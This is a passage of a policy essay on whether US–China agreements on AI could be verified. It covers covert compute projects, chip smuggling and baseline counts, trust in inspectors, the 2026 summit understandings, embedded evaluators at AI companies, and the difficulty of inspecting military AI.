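This is a reasonable argument about who would win a race to superintelligence, but it is much less reassuring about what else the project could do. Half a million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to the company's Jared Kaplan. A state with the right methods and data could therefore train a model on that scale every week, and a military might find plenty of uses for models three years behind the frontier.

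The group is very confident that by 2040 in its scenario there would be no covert project left to find, because lie detectors and methods for checking computers without exposing secrets would have improved. Without these improvements, it still thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of this size, but it is less sure. Its confidence for 2040 depends partly on a lie detector that nobody has built. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about them.

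Some critics worry more about how few chips a project might need than about how many are missing. One reader of the announcement argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A did too little to stop them. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory was unlikely to discover such an algorithm. If the first reader is right, almost any register of chips would fail, because inspectors would have to find every small cluster in the world.

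The same reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers could tell one another, with Chinese officials inside American laboratories and vice versa. A third commenter objected that if the two governments learned of a very efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could run it without the other knowing.

Plan A would instead require researchers to make their ideas public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal and expresses the hope that openness would help people learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. If all legitimate frontier research had to be public, an expert who published nothing would also be much more suspicious than one is today. But every published idea would be available to the covert project too, which is presumably why the plan aims for few new algorithms.

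### Who checks the first count?

Many of these schemes rely on a starting figure that somebody has to trust. If a government hides 100,000 chips before the first inspection, the register will omit them even if it lists every other chip correctly, and inspectors could spend years confirming a false total.

AI chips already have this problem because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate exceeds the computing hardware of the whole covert project in Plan A. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would find them. But the sales records inspectors would use to trace them may name a false buyer in another country, and the Chinese companies that own the chips have not broken any promise to China by keeping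 quiet about them.

An uncertain baseline can also make an honest state look guilty. If American officials believed the highest estimate and China declared 600,000 smuggled chips, they might conclude that a million were missing. Iraq's declaration raised a similar problem.

The usual reply is that inspectors can check several figures against each other. They can compare a factory's output with sales records, sales with chips in buildings, and chips with electricity use. A government that hid chips would have to make all of these figures agree and keep the people involved quiet. Errors in the total chip count also matter less over time, because old chips wear out and fall behind new ones that inspectors have tracked from the factory. I find this convincing for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips for years, but not for one that needs a few hundred.

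Trust in the inspectors is a separate problem. They may spy for their own government, and a host may bribe or mislead them. Both their equipment and the chips they inspect could contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined, and methods that let a computer check data without a person seeing it. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both rivals would trust with sensitive work "a tall order". Scher also warns that a government could use the same monitoring to suppress legitimate research or its political opponents.

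A state can also refuse inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors can treat obstruction as a sign of a violation. This works best when an innocent state has little to lose by admitting inspectors, but a navy with a secret sonar laboratory could expose a lot even if it has broken no rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

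No agreement between the United States and China in 2026 contained anything inspectors could verify. After a September summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump said that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but there seems to be no public report that it has.

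A channel for incidents would carry only what each government chose to send. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Even so, repeated contact might help with verification later. If one side warned of an accident that the other had already detected, the warning would be some evidence that the first side reported honestly.

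Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that military decisions involving AI should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

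Calls to slow the development of the most powerful models have discussed verification in more detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic, which he runs, committed to this at once. He calls it the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He outlined legislation that would include such evaluators in a second essay on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

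Embedded evaluators could learn a lot about a declared company, including how it trains unreleased models. They would be much less likely to learn about a classified project elsewhere, and a government might exclude them from its contracts with that company. Amodei also wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he takes seriously how hard it is to verify what those governments do. He rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

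In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues had taken a more cautious position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They weren't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, but recommended faster work on verification technology so that rivals who distrust each other could make an agreement if they ever wanted one. This seems sensible because few of the technical methods are ready. A government that waits for a crisis before developing them would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies.

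### Would any of this work for military AI?

Most military AI falls below the scale these schemes address. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 would be far outside their scope, as would most ship detectors, sonar classifiers and drone controllers. No treaty requires states to declare such projects, so inspectors have no declarations to check.

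Rules about how an army *uses* AI are even harder to verify. An inspector could watch a drone's software ask an operator for permission before firing, but the operator could load a different version the next day or approve every request without looking. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who wants clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Until the two governments define those limits, an inspector would not know what counted as a breach.

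Inspection would also expose the information that militaries have the best reasons to hide. To confirm what a targeting system does, an inspector would have to learn what it recognises and perhaps when it fails, and an enemy could use that knowledge to fool it. The Pentagon withheld from the American public the list of objects that Project Maven looked for, so it would be very unlikely to show the list to Chinese inspectors.

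States could still count the chips at a large military data centre without seeing the programs running on them, if both sides allowed visits to bases. An agreement that limited the largest models could apply to armies as well as companies, and Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods might support. Whistleblowers can reveal a project of any size, though a state would treat most of them as traitors.

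States could take the more modest step of exchanging lists of their military AI projects, giving each project's title, responsible organisation and general purpose. Nobody could verify that a list was complete, but analysts would have something to compare with papers and tenders, as nuclear inspectors had in Egypt. If the PLA declared 40 projects on drone swarms and a paper described another at an unlisted laboratory, foreign governments could ask about that specific project. The PLA could leave its most sensitive work off the list or refuse to exchange one, and nothing currently obliges it or the Pentagon to do otherwise.
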